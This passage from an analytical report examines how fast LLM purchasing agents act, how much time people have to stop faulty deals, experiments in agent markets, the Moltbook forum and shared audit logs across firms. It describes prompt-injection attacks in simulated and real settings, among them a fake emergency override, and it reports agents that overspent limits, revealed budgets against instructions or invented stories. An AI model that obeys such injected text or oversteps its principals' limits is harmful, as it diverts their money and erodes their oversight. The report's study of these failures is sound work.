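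H, the time until people can no longer undo the harm, also differs here because overcharging has no single moment when it becomes irreversible. In the cake-box example, that moment was 3 p.m., when the mill cut the cardboard. Here, each sale overcharges the buyer a little, and the total grows until someone intervenes. An authority that acts after three years can still protect future customers, but to repay past ones it would have to find out who bought how much fuel, at which station and on which day.

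## Whether slower agents leave more time to intervene

Trading programs react within microseconds, while a language-model agent usually needs seconds to answer one message. If automated trading is dangerous because it is fast, agents should be much safer. Knight Capital's software made 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. Two agents that took 50 seconds to agree on each deal would need more than six years to make as many. If someone noticed a fault 30 minutes after it began, those two agents would have made 36 deals, few enough for staff to cancel by phone.

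The delay is also hard to remove. Most language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so even very fast chips are unlikely to produce a whole answer in microseconds. After the agents agree, someone still has to make and deliver the goods.

### How long agents take

How long a reply takes depends on the wait before the first token and how many tokens per second the model then writes. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, a regularly updated comparison of models, shows a wide range. Celeris-1 writes 1,663 tokens a second and finishes an answer of about 500 tokens in 0.84 seconds. Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest effort setting takes almost 11 minutes and spends only the last five seconds writing the answer. The wait includes the time a model spends "thinking", according to Artificial Analysis' *モデル比較*. GPT-6 Astra takes 11 seconds at low effort and four minutes at maximum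 effort, so the effort setting can affect the delay far more than the writing speed does.

Agents doing routine work tend to fall at the quick end of this range. In *Held While Waiting*, Sreenivasa (2026) ran agents on a benchmark of customer-service requests from a simulated shopper. The agents waited a median of 2.7 seconds for each reply from the model, and a whole conversation took 33 seconds on average. The replies were short, at about 100 tokens, and each further token added about 19 milliseconds. The wait did not depend on the length of the conversation so far, but these conversations were short too. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that GPT-6 Sol's wait for the first token grew from 1.3 seconds with about 50,000 tokens of earlier text to 17.4 seconds with about 850,000. A short negotiation never produces that much text, though an agent that has worked all day might.

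Agents also wait for their tools. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 430,000 tool calls by 43 developers' coding agents. The median call took 0.3 seconds, but the mean was about 17 seconds because the 4% of calls that lasted over a minute accounted for 85% of the total tool time. *SPORK* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a web-research benchmark, where the median call took 1.2 seconds and one in twenty took 70 seconds or more.

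The connections themselves add little delay. *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) measured 0.39 milliseconds for an MCP message within one computer and estimated about 30 milliseconds for a server elsewhere in the same region. In *Tool Use as Action* (2026), which tested agents that manage a mobile network, passing tasks and results between agents took only a small part of the total time.

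### A deal in 50 seconds

Suppose the bakery's agent and the box maker's agent exchange ten messages of 300 tokens each. At 100 tokens a second, each message takes three seconds to write. Two more seconds per message cover the wait for the first token and a quick tool call. The deal then takes

10 × (3 + 2) = 50 seconds

In 45 minutes, one pair of agents can make 54 such deals. If each deal is an $860 order, the pair commits its buyer to about $46,000. A thousand pairs would make 54,000 deals in that time and commit their buyers to about $46 million.

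An assumption of 50 seconds seems reasonable given Sreenivasa's 33-second conversations, but the time can vary greatly between models. The other rows of the table apply Artificial Analysis's figures to the same ten messages and leave out tool calls.

| Model and setting | Time per deal | Deals per pair in 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 50 s | 54 |
| Celeris-1 | 7 s | 374 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 72 s | 37 |
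| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 7 min | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 1 h 48 min | 0 |

The slow settings would probably be quicker in practice than in tests, since a message about cake boxes requires less reasoning than a typical test question.

A thousand pairs of agents need little hardware apart from the computers that run the models. Sreenivasa, who works for Amazon's cloud division but did the study independently, calculates that 1,000 simultaneous conversations keep only 2 to 15 processor cores busy, because the agent software spends nearly all its time waiting. Amazon's hosting service for agents allows each customer 2,500 open sessions by default in most regions and 5,000 in the others. The cost of the models and a shortage of useful deals are more likely to limit the number of agents.

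Who runs the agents also affects whether anyone sees the total. A company with a thousand purchasing agents sees the $46 million in its own spending report, but if a thousand companies have one agent each, every company sees only its own $46,000.

### Four quantities behind "speed"

The word "speed" covers four different quantities:

- **Time per step** is how long an agent takes to read, decide and act once.
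- **Steps until harm** is how many steps the agents can take before the harm becomes permanent.
- **Agents in parallel** is how many agents make the same mistake at the same time.
- **Frequency of human checks** is how often a person looks at what the agents have done.

The comparison with trading programs is only about how long each step takes. An agent that takes ten minutes to decide can still do lasting damage in its first step, for instance by uploading a file of 10,000 orders that an ordinary program then sends within seconds.

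Even a slow loop can repeat many times before a person who checks once a day notices it. Suppose a faulty stock count makes the bakery's agent order fresh cream every hour, and the manager reads the orders at 9 each morning. If the fault begins at 10 a.m., the agent has placed 23 orders by the time the manager looks, and the dairy has delivered many of them. A check every two hours would have caught the fault after one or two orders. The booksellers' programs on Amazon changed their prices only about once a day, yet their loop may have run for weeks before anyone noticed.

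Many agents working in parallel can also make up for slow steps. In Wang and Saxena's simulated crash, each agent made a decision only every four minutes, yet 400 DeepSeek agents nearly doubled the fall in price. But parallel agents do not speed up a single chain. An order that passes from the bakery to the box factory to the mill takes just as long when a thousand other orders are moving at the same time.

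A very fast loop between agents can be harmless if payment and production are delayed. A thousand pairs of agents could make 54,000 faulty deals by noon without lasting damage if a person has to release the day's payments at 5 p.m. and sellers don't produce or ship anything before then. If the box factory starts printing as soon as the agents agree, delaying payment protects the bakery's money but leaves the factory with unwanted boxes.

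Little is known about how often people check purchasing agents. Zhu and colleagues measured a related delay, how long developers took to send their coding agents another message. The median was 1.4 minutes, but one wait in ten lasted more than 20.6 minutes and one in a hundred more than 13.9 hours. At 50 seconds a deal, a pair of agents could make one deal in the median wait, 24 in 20.6 minutes and about 1,000 in 13.9 hours. The comparison is rough, because a coding agent has often finished its task before the developer replies, and the developer may feel less urgency than someone whose agent is still spending money.

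### Pressure to answer faster

A firm can speed up its agents without waiting for better technology. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra answers about 23 times faster at low effort than at maximum effort, but its score on the site's intelligence index falls from 57 to 43. K2 Horizon, one of the fastest models at 681 tokens a second, scores only 18. A firm might prefer the slow setting when buying machinery for a factory, but a faster, less capable model may be good enough for buying cake boxes.

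Competition could push firms toward quick answers even when they would rather be careful. In Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market for agents, sellers gained from replying first. If buyers' agents in real markets behave the same way, a seller that spends four minutes on each offer will lose business to one that answers in ten seconds.

How much a faster model would shorten the whole process depends on the model's share of the running time, and measurements of that share differ. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that the model took 71–98% of the running time. In Zhu and colleagues' data it took about 41%, with tools taking most of the rest. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) falls in between, with tools taking 13–48%. The studies measured different tasks, so all these results could be right. Making the model ten times faster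 would make the agent more than eight times faster if the model takes 98% of the time, but only 1.6 times faster if it takes 41%. In the cake-box example, 20 seconds of other delays would remain even if the model wrote instantly.

Engineers are also trying to shorten those delays. SPORK, for instance, has the running model guess ahead to reduce the time lost to tool calls. But a buyer can't speed up a supplier's slow database, and some tools require a person to answer.

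### Approval steps, spending limits and business hours

Firms can deliberately keep a delay by requiring a person to approve each deal, however fast the agents are, but this takes many reviewers. A thousand pairs of agents make 20 deals a second, so if each review takes 30 seconds, the firms would need 600 reviewers working without a break. Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures to guard against, and Breeden considers it unlikely that a person can realistically approve every action of every agent. Six reviewers are enough if ordinary software refers only the most unusual 1% of deals to them, but this works only if the faulty deals are among that 1%.

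A spending limit caps the loss without slowing the agent down. With a limit of $10,000 a day, the bakery's agent could place 11 orders of $860 in about nine minutes before it had to stop. The manager could come back the next morning to a loss of known size. But the limit applies to each agent rather than to the firm as a whole, so a thousand agents with the same limit could spend almost $9.5 million in those nine minutes.

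Business hours can delay when harm becomes permanent. If the mill starts cutting cardboard at 8 a.m., a mistaken order that arrives at 6 p.m. can be canceled for the next 14 hours. But the people who would notice the mistake may also have gone home, so the delay helps only if someone checks the orders before the mill opens. An x402 payment has no such delay, because the blockchain runs all night.

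### What the Bank of England's consortium said

The Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority run an AI Consortium with members from banks, technology companies and universities. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record that members discussed how agents may shorten the time decisions take in ways that strain circuit breakers, kill switches (controls that immediately stop a participant's activity) and the usual procedures for escalating problems to senior staff.

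Members were apparently comparing agents with people, so their concern may not contradict the objection. A bank's decisions become slower when it replaces a trading program with an agent, but faster when an agent takes over a decision that a manager used to make. Replacing trading programs with agents seems rare so far. Breeden says that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research.

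Not all members agreed that the risk was new. Some wanted the group to consider whether markets with AI differ from algorithmic trading in general. Members also noted two points that don't concern how fast a single agent acts: AI is less predictable than traditional programs, and its scale has different effects.

The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for the June meeting describe two kinds of failure. In one, a shared provider fails and trouble spreads within minutes. In the other, errors build up gradually at several firms and become visible only when someone compares them. Slower agents would help little in either case, because an outage reaches every customer of the provider at once, and a gradual error can go on for months when no firm sees enough of it. The members raised these as possibilities, not as reports of real incidents, and they were not speaking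 for the Bank or the FCA.

UK Finance, an industry body, reports that the Bank's tests of financial firms may also add AI scenarios in which several firms fail together and have less time to react. But those tests deal with cyberattacks and technical failures, not with agents that make bad deals.

### When the objection holds

For agents that repeat the same mistake in every deal, the number of mistaken deals before they stop is roughly

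number of pairs × (D + A + S) / time per deal

where D + A + S is the time from the start of the fault until the stop reaches every agent. The objection holds if the firm can live with that many mistakes. Suppose the bakery has one purchasing agent, and an alarm lets staff stop it five minutes after a fault begins. The agent will have made six bad deals, worth $5,160. Software trading at Knight's pace would have made more than 400,000 trades in the same five minutes, so here the slower agent makes an enormous difference.

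A thousand pairs make 6,000 bad deals in the same five minutes, and one pair checked only once a day can make 1,728. The objection is therefore convincing when there are few agents, staff are on duty and receive alarms, and no single deal can do lasting damage. It is weak for large fleets that share a fault, and it fails for a single order that nobody can cancel.

Slower agents mainly give other software time to intervene. Five seconds between messages is too short for a person to read and consider an offer, but an ordinary program can compare its quantity and price with past orders in a few milliseconds. In high-frequency trading, a delay that long could make a firm lose the trade, but it would be unnoticeable between two agents that take 50 seconds to agree.

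## What has been observed when agents deal with agents

The booksellers' programs and the simulated trading agents reacted to prices. Purchasing agents may also have to negotiate in words, and researchers have begun to test how well they do it. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market for restaurant meals and contractors' services. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had pairs of agents haggle over electronics, vehicles and real estate. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which agents traded employees' real belongings. The least controlled setting was Moltbook, a public forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026.

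| Setting | Different operators? | Real money? | Could anyone stop everything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues' market | No | No | Yes, the researchers |
| Zhu, Sun and colleagues' negotiations | No | No | Yes, the researchers |
| Project Deal | No, one operator for 69 principals | Yes, after the bargaining was over | Yes, Anthropic |
| Moltbook | Yes, thousands | Probably some cryptocurrency | The forum could close, but the agents could keep running |

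None of these settings combines ordinary trade, different operators and real money. In the three markets, no sale required the seller to order from a supplier, so there were no chains like the one from the bakery to the mill. One organization could also see every message and end the test at any moment, so the markets show how agents bargain but cannot test the premises that no operator sees or stops the whole chain. Moltbook can test those premises, but its agents mostly wrote posts rather than traded.

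The card networks' pilots involve real money and separate firms, but a successful test purchase provides little evidence of how often agents overpay or misunderstand each other.

### Agents that take the first offer

In the Microsoft simulation, assistant agents buy for customers and service agents sell for businesses. A customer's agent searches a catalog, asks businesses about prices and amenities, receives proposals and pays for one of them. All messages pass through a central server. The customers, businesses and money are invented. The larger version of the market has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

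The researchers scored each purchase with the formula

utility = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the order meets all the customer's requirements and 0 if it misses any of them. The value is twice the average price of the items. Suppose a customer wants a dish that costs $11 on average, at a restaurant with live music. The value is $22, so buying the dish for $10 at a suitable restaurant scores $12. Buying it for $10 at a restaurant without music scores −$10.

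When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total score. Scores were lower when the agents had to search for themselves. Lengthening the list of results from 3 businesses to 100 lowered the total score by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could choose from.

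The agents also strongly favored the first offer to arrive. Depending on the model and the market, they accepted the first proposal 60–100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first one every time in some tests. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the business that replies first, but in their least biased result, agents accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, which is only a 4.5-fold difference. The order of businesses in the search results had little effect on the leading models' choices.

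Taking the first acceptable offer makes sense if waiting would bring nothing better, so these percentages don't show how much the customers lost. But the agents had instructions to find the lowest price, and a single offer isn't enough to establish the lowest price.

Comparing offers also helps catch mistakes. Suppose the box maker's agent misplaces a decimal point and quotes $8,600 for an $860 order. A second quote would reveal the error, but an agent that accepts the first quote before the second arrives has already committed its principal, which shortens H. A firm can prevent this on its own by having ordinary software block every payment until at least two quotes are in.

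The simulation also included dishonest sellers. Some businesses put fake awards or invented reviews in their descriptions, and others warned of food poisoning at competing restaurants. The most aggressive descriptions used *prompt injection*, text written so that a model treats it as an instruction. One posed as an emergency override and claimed a competitor had closed because of an E. coli outbreak.

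Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by these manipulation attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, though the strongest prompt injection had some effect on Gemini. With GPT-4o and two smaller models, prompt injection often diverted all payments to the dishonest business. One business's description can therefore mislead many firms' agents at once if they run on a vulnerable model, even though the agents never communicate with each other.

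All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. The market was also static, with no returning customers, reviews or refunds, so a dishonest restaurant had no reputation to lose.

### Overspending and bad bargains

Zhu, Sun and colleagues tested bargaining in more detail. Both agents knew a product's retail price, but only the buyer's agent knew the budget and only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. They could haggle for up to 30 rounds. Each of nine models played both roles against every model, including itself, for 50 products at five budgets each, for a total of 20,250 negotiations. The retail prices were real, but GPT-4o estimated the wholesale costs.

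The buyers' budgets ranged from 120% of the retail price down to 80% of the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget, any price the buyer could afford was a loss for the seller, so every possible deal broke one side's instructions. The agents should have walked away, but some made a deal anyway. Across all budgets, the small model Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its limit in 11.8% of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in 7.9% as a seller. The corresponding rates for GPT-4.1 were 2.2% and 0.7%. OpenAI's o3 was the strongest negotiator overall, but it exceeded its budget more often than the much weaker GPT-4o mini, in 2.7% of cases compared with 0.4%.

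These rates should not be applied directly to real purchasing. All the overspending came from tests in which the budget was deliberately set below the retail price. The budget was also only a sentence in the agent's instructions. Under AP2, the software that checks the manager's limits would have refused these payments.

A spending limit doesn't stop an agent from overpaying within that limit. When the budget was above the retail price, some buyers' agents paid more than the list price. This often happened after the seller's agent asked about the budget and the buyer's agent revealed it, although it had been instructed to avoid this. The seller's agent then raised its price toward that figure. Even when they didn't pay more than the list price, agents with large budgets bargained less. The average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller at the top of the budget range than at the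 bottom.

A firm may give its agent a generous spending limit to avoid constant requests for approval. The limit prevents a disaster but may also make every purchase a little more expensive. Keeping the limit in the payment software and giving the agent a lower target price would probably help, though the experiment did not test this.

Some buyers' agents also got stuck and kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named its final one, until they ran out of rounds. In a real purchase this would waste time and computing power, but a cap on the number of rounds would end it.

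Agents running weaker models got worse deals. Compared with negotiations in which both sides used DeepSeek-R1, buyers with a weaker model paid 1–2% more and sellers with a weaker model earned 7–14% less. These figures are based on average payments of about $1.4 million, so they mostly reflect real estate and may not hold for phones. A seller might not notice even a large loss, because each sale looks normal.

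### Project Deal

Anthropic tested whether people notice such a disadvantage when the goods are their own. In December 2025, it ran a week-long market for 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Claude, the company's language model, first interviewed each participant about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. The answers became instructions for a personal agent with a $100 budget. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on the company's Slack without checking with anyone before agreeing.

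Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel but carried out the deals from only one run, in which every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. The agents in that run made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listings. Participants later met to exchange the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls. They received their budgets as gift cards, adjusted for what their agents had bought and sold.

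In two of the other runs, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Nobody carried out the deals from these runs. Participants with Opus made about two more deals each than those with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less; the average price in all runs was about $20. In one case, agents for the same buyer and seller agreed on $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku was selling it and $65 when Opus was.

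The participants apparently did not notice. On a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. They also ranked the results of the four runs. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. The ranking is therefore consistent with nobody noticing, but 28 people are too few to rule out that some did.

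Real customers would find it harder to notice, because these participants could compare four outcomes side by side, while a firm sees only the deals its own agent made. D could therefore be very long for a fault that costs two dollars per purchase. A firm could shorten D by having a second model negotiate some of the same purchases as a test.

Participants' instructions also gave them less control than they might have expected. Some told their agents to bargain hard, but this had no statistically significant effect on how often items sold or, after adjusting for asking prices, on sale prices. In Fish and colleagues' pricing experiments, small changes in the wording of instructions did affect prices. These results come from different tasks and do not contradict each other, but they suggest that a manager cannot easily predict what a new instruction will do.

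Some of the agents' mistakes were easier to see. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Another made up a story about having just moved into a new place while arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog. That was harmless, but if an agent made up a delivery date, the other firm could make plans around it.

People had plenty of time to intervene in Anthropic's experiment, even though the agents made every decision alone. Participants exchanged the goods only after all four runs had ended and they had seen the results, so Anthropic could have canceled a bad deal before then. Few businesses can wait that long between agreement and delivery, but many could wait a few hours.

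The participants also had little reason to cheat. They were colleagues who had volunteered, and one told his agent that he wanted others to think he was nice. Anthropic warns that agents dealing with corporations may face very different incentives, and it doesn't recommend letting agents trade without human approval.

### The AI Village

In the AI Village, a project of the nonprofit Sage, agents have their own computers, internet access and a shared chat, and the public can watch them work toward goals such as raising money for charity or selling merchandise. The agents run on models from competing companies, but Sage operates all of them and can switch them all off. They mostly cooperate with each other and deal with people outside the project, rather than with other firms' agents. The project provides good examples of how agents go wrong over long periods, but it was not designed to measure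 how often they do.

### Moltbook

Moltbook is a forum on which AI agents post, comment and vote. Most of its agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software for personal agents that wakes an agent every few hours to read the forum and decide whether to write something. Their owners are ordinary internet users who have no agreement with each other, so this is a real case of agents with different operators. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites a finding by the security company Wiz that only about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents the platform claimed.

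Simula's *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (Riegler and Gautam, 2026) covers Moltbook's first 72 hours, from 28 to 31 January. The Norwegian research laboratory found 506 prompt injection attempts, or 2.6% of the 19,802 posts it analyzed. The attempts were concentrated, and Riegler and Gautam traced 60 of them to a single account, whose posts told agents to vote for the post and follow certain accounts. If the attempts had been spread evenly over the forum, an agent reading 50 posts would have had about a 73% chance of meeting at least one.

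The assessment concludes that manipulation between agents is "effective and scalable", but it counts attempts and gives no success rate. In the Microsoft simulation, the better models ignored most such instructions, which is a reason for caution about that conclusion. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Riegler also says that people had instructed the most manipulative agents to behave that way, so these agents hadn't turned malicious independently.

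Later counts of prompt injection differ widely. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, a self-published analysis, puts injection attempts at 10% of items. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) examined nine days of posts and found that 3.7% of attacks used prompt injection, while 31.9% used social engineering, or attempts to persuade or deceive. The 10% and 3.7% figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of all content and the second is a share of attacks. Social engineering may be the larger problem for firms, because a filter that looks for hidden commands would miss a plausible lie about a supplier.

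The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* warns that one malicious instruction could pass through the entire network, because each agent's output becomes another agent's input. This would require a branching ratio above one. Li's data suggest that conversations, at least, did not spread this way. About 94% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and a thread lost more than half of its opening post's characteristics within a single reply. This is only indirect evidence about how malicious instructions spread, because an agent can follow one without replying.

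Trade may be different because a purchase order has to keep its quantity exactly, whereas a forum comment usually changes the subject a little. The bakery's mistaken order for 20,000 boxes reached the mill at its full size because the box factory's agent did its job correctly. The short conversations on Moltbook are therefore no reason to expect errors to fade in a supply chain.

Li also tried to estimate how many agents acted on their own. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at regular intervals, while prompts from a person make the intervals irregular. Li divided the standard deviation of each agent's intervals by their average, so an agent that posts exactly every four hours scores zero. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15% scored below 0.5, which Li counts as autonomous, and 55% scored above 1, which he counts as influenced by people.

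Irregular timing does not prove that a person was involved, since an agent might skip days on which it finds nothing interesting. A 44-hour outage at Moltbook after a security breach provided a partial check, because owners had to reconnect their agents by hand when the site returned. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 88% had irregular timing, compared with 37% overall. That fits Li's reading, because owners who were actively using their agents would notice the outage first.

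Moltbook's flaws made the question harder to answer. The news site 404 Media, whose investigation Li cites, reported that anyone could use the exposed database to post as any agent. In a commercial dispute, the same flaw would lengthen A, because the firms would first have to find out whether an agent had placed the order.

**Who could stop it.** Moltbook's operator could stop agents that it did not run, at least on its own site. Four accounts had produced about 32% of all comments, some of them less than a second apart. After the platform intervened, this activity fell to 0.5% of the total. The outage had an even broader effect, because it silenced every agent at once, and three quarters of the agents that Li classed as autonomous never reappeared in his data. Some owners may not have noticed the outage, and others may have lost interest. The example still counts against the claim that nobody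 can stop agents with different operators. If all their messages pass through one venue, the venue can do it. (That venue now belongs to Meta, according to a Reuters report from March that *Form Without Function* (2026) cites.)

Closing the Moltbook forum does not switch off the agents, which may also have access to their owners' files or digital wallets. Fortune (2026) reports that on ClawHub, a site where OpenClaw users share add-ons, someone uploaded 14 fake crypto-trading tools within days, and the tools infected users' computers. Taking Moltbook offline would not have protected those users, because the attack did not involve posts on the forum.

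Almost a fifth of the posts in Simula's sample were about cryptocurrency, and one bot offered tokens that users could withdraw to an outside wallet. Some owners may have lost money this way, but the assessment does not measure losses. Moltbook is therefore better evidence about manipulation and control than about trade.

### The Hugging Face attack and rumors of crashes

An incident in July 2026 shows how long it can take to trace an attack to the agents behind it. AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its August technical report. The agents were not trading, and a single company ran them all, so the incident is not evidence that trade between firms shrinks the window. It does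 show that being able to switch off every agent is of little use until the operator knows its agents are responsible. The dates give only a rough idea of D and A, because Hugging Face may have noticed the attack before disclosing it.

Blogs also describe market crashes that AI trading agents supposedly caused in early 2026, including a "$500 million" event and a "February wick" (a wick is the thin line that a brief jump or fall in price leaves on a chart). These stories are rumors unless a regulator, an exchange or an established news outlet confirms them. Ordinary trading programs have also caused such falls, and a price chart does not show what kind of software placed the orders. Even for a confirmed crash, an investigator would need records that identify the accounts and the software behind them to show that language-model agents were responsible.

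## Shared records and monitoring across firms

No operator saw the whole chain that followed the bakery's mistaken order for 20,000 cake boxes, but the three companies together recorded all of it. Their logs might look like this (the entries are invented):

| | Bakery | Box factory | Mill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order number | PO-4471 | SO-88213 for the boxes, P-5520 for the cardboard | J-317 |
| Time the order appears | 09:02:10, local time | 08:58:15, on a clock four minutes slow | 13:03:05, universal time |
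| Goods | 2,000 packs of ten | 20,000 units | 5,000 sheets |
| Other party | Supplier 12 | Customer 1093, board vendor 3 | Account 77 |
| Retention | 30 days | 1 year | 90 days |
| Found in no other log | The manager's request for 2,000 boxes | The link between boxes and cardboard | The 3 p.m. cutting time |

The bakery's log is the only one that shows the order was wrong, but the deadline for cancelling it is recorded only in the mill's log. Searching the mill's log for the order number, PO-4471, finds nothing. The companies' clocks also disagree, so the mill appears to have received the order almost four minutes before the bakery sent it. If a dispute begins six weeks later, the bakery will already have deleted its entries.

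Stock market regulators have had the same trouble. As the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) explains, two sets of records can be linked only if they share certain fields and those fields are detailed enough. Translating records into one format introduces errors, and staff have to link by hand whatever the software cannot match.

### Joining the logs

The first of the proposed repair's four parts is an identifier that links each agent to an accountable principal. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, call this identity binding. Someone verifies the principal's identity and links it to the agent or its actions, much as a license plate links a car to a driver. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and release it only when, for instance, a court needs it. Each running copy of an agent should also have its own identifier,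 because two copies of the same software may work for different people.

Next, the bakery's agent attaches a random number, called a trace identifier, to its order. Every later agent copies the number into the messages that follow from that order, so one search finds PO-4471, SO-88213, P-5520 and J-317. If the factory buys cardboard for five customers at once, its order has to carry five trace identifiers. If one agent drops the number, the search misses the records that follow from that agent's messages.

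Each company then signs its own log entries with a private cryptographic key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

Finally, the companies send a hash (a cryptographic fingerprint) of each signed entry to a shared log. Each line of this log also contains a hash of the line before it. Changing or deleting an old line would therefore change every later hash, and a company that had kept a recent one would notice. This makes the log tamper-evident. The entries themselves can stay with the companies, so the mill doesn't learn what the bakery paid. (A hash of a bare price would not keep it secret, since a rival could hash every plausible price and compare. The company has to mix in a random number first.)

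Shared records would mainly help by shortening A, the time it takes to understand a fault and find someone with the authority to act. In the three-company example, the stop came half an hour too late. If staff could look up the whole chain and A fell from two and a half hours to one, the companies would have an hour to spare. They would still need someone at each company with the authority to cancel.

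### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this entry and that nobody has changed it since. It does not prove that the entry is true. The bakery's agent's signature on the order for 2,000 packs would have been as valid as its signature on any other order. A signature also doesn't prove that the time is right, that the agent wasn't following a malicious instruction, or that a thief hadn't copied the key.

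A tamper-evident log shows that an entry has disappeared, but not that a company never made one. Recording every message at both ends helps, because an order that appears only in the factory's log points to a gap in the bakery's, but it also doubles the amount of data. Trading firms have urged the SEC to drop some double reporting for that reason, and the SEC asks in the concept release whether doing so would reduce accuracy.

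Standards bodies are working on parts of this system. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for following a request through a company's software, already passes trace identifiers from one program to the next, and its contributors have been agreeing on common names for the steps an agent takes. An October 2025 white paper on agent identity from the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, found that existing standards work tolerably within one organization but poorly when agents pass authority to each other across several. In early 2026 the US standards agency NIST asked for comments on how firms should identify and authorize agents and log their actions. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues still counted agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure.

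Trace identifiers and signatures are old technologies. Getting many firms to use the same version is harder than building them, as the history of US stock markets shows.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

After the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the SEC lacked the data to explain it. It had to ask the exchanges for the data, and this delayed its report by nearly five months, according to The Fiscal Times. On 26 May the SEC proposed a single record of every order in US-listed shares and options, from the customer's first instruction to the trade or cancellation. This became the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT).

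The SEC originally proposed that exchanges and brokers report every event in real time and that each order carry one identifier for its whole life. It estimated that building the system would cost about $4 billion. Many commenters objected to the burden, and the final rule, the SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), dropped both requirements. Firms instead report by 8 a.m. on the next trading day. They use their own order identifiers, and the central database links one firm's identifier to the next, a method the exchanges' plan calls a "daisy chain".

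The SEC approved the exchanges' plan for the CAT in 2016, and the exchanges announced in July 2024, 14 years after the first proposal, that it was fully in place. It would still cover only part of the Flash Crash because it does not include futures, such as the fund company's 75,000 E-minis.

In 2016 the SEC expected the CAT to cost about $55.8 million a year to run, but the exchanges' initial budget for 2025 was over $248 million. Costs rose partly because there was far more data than expected. The plan was based on 14.6 trillion records a year, and in 2024 the CAT took in 154 trillion events. After cuts, the budget for 2026 was about $156 million. The exchanges are now allowed to delete data after three years.

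**Privacy.** The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market campaign group, called the CAT "one of the most intrusive surveillance programs in the financial sector" in *Victory for liberty*. The SEC dropped the requirement to report social security numbers in 2020, and names, addresses and years of birth in 2025. Its *Exemption From The Requirement To Report Certain Personally Identifiable Information* (2025) cites the risk that a thief could use the data to impersonate customers. The CAT still assigns each customer a code, so regulators can follow one customer's trades across brokers and then ask a broker for the name. The same arrangement could work for agents, but its weakness is that a foreign customer who shows different documents to different brokers may get several codes.

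In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the rule that divided the costs of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), calling it arbitrary, but left the system running, as Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025) reports. The SEC approved a two-year replacement in March 2026. According to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*, it splits each trade's share of CAT costs evenly among the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. Opponents challenged the new rule in the same court within days. A separate lawsuit disputes the SEC's power to require the CAT at all. The New Civil Liberties Alliance, which supported the 2025 challenge, argues that Congress never authorized the CAT (NCLA 2025).

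Few of the institutions that rely on the CAT want to lose it. *SEC Urged To Adopt CAT To Fix Market Surveillance Tool* (Corso, 2026) reports that the exchanges told the SEC in June 2026 that there was "no realistic fallback". On 20 November the SEC (2026) proposed to take over the CAT from the exchanges and pay for it with congressional funding. Firms would keep reporting much the same data. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* explains that the SEC considers the present structure, with 29 owners, too difficult to run. The proposal is open for comment, so the exchanges still run the CAT.

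The CAT had advantages that a record of trade between agents would lack. Every exchange and broker already needed a license, one regulator could order them all to report, and a share is the same product everywhere. Box makers have no such regulator, and their products vary. But three companies that deal with each other regularly could require a trace identifier and accurate clocks in their contracts, and they don't need a national database.

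### Records in time to act

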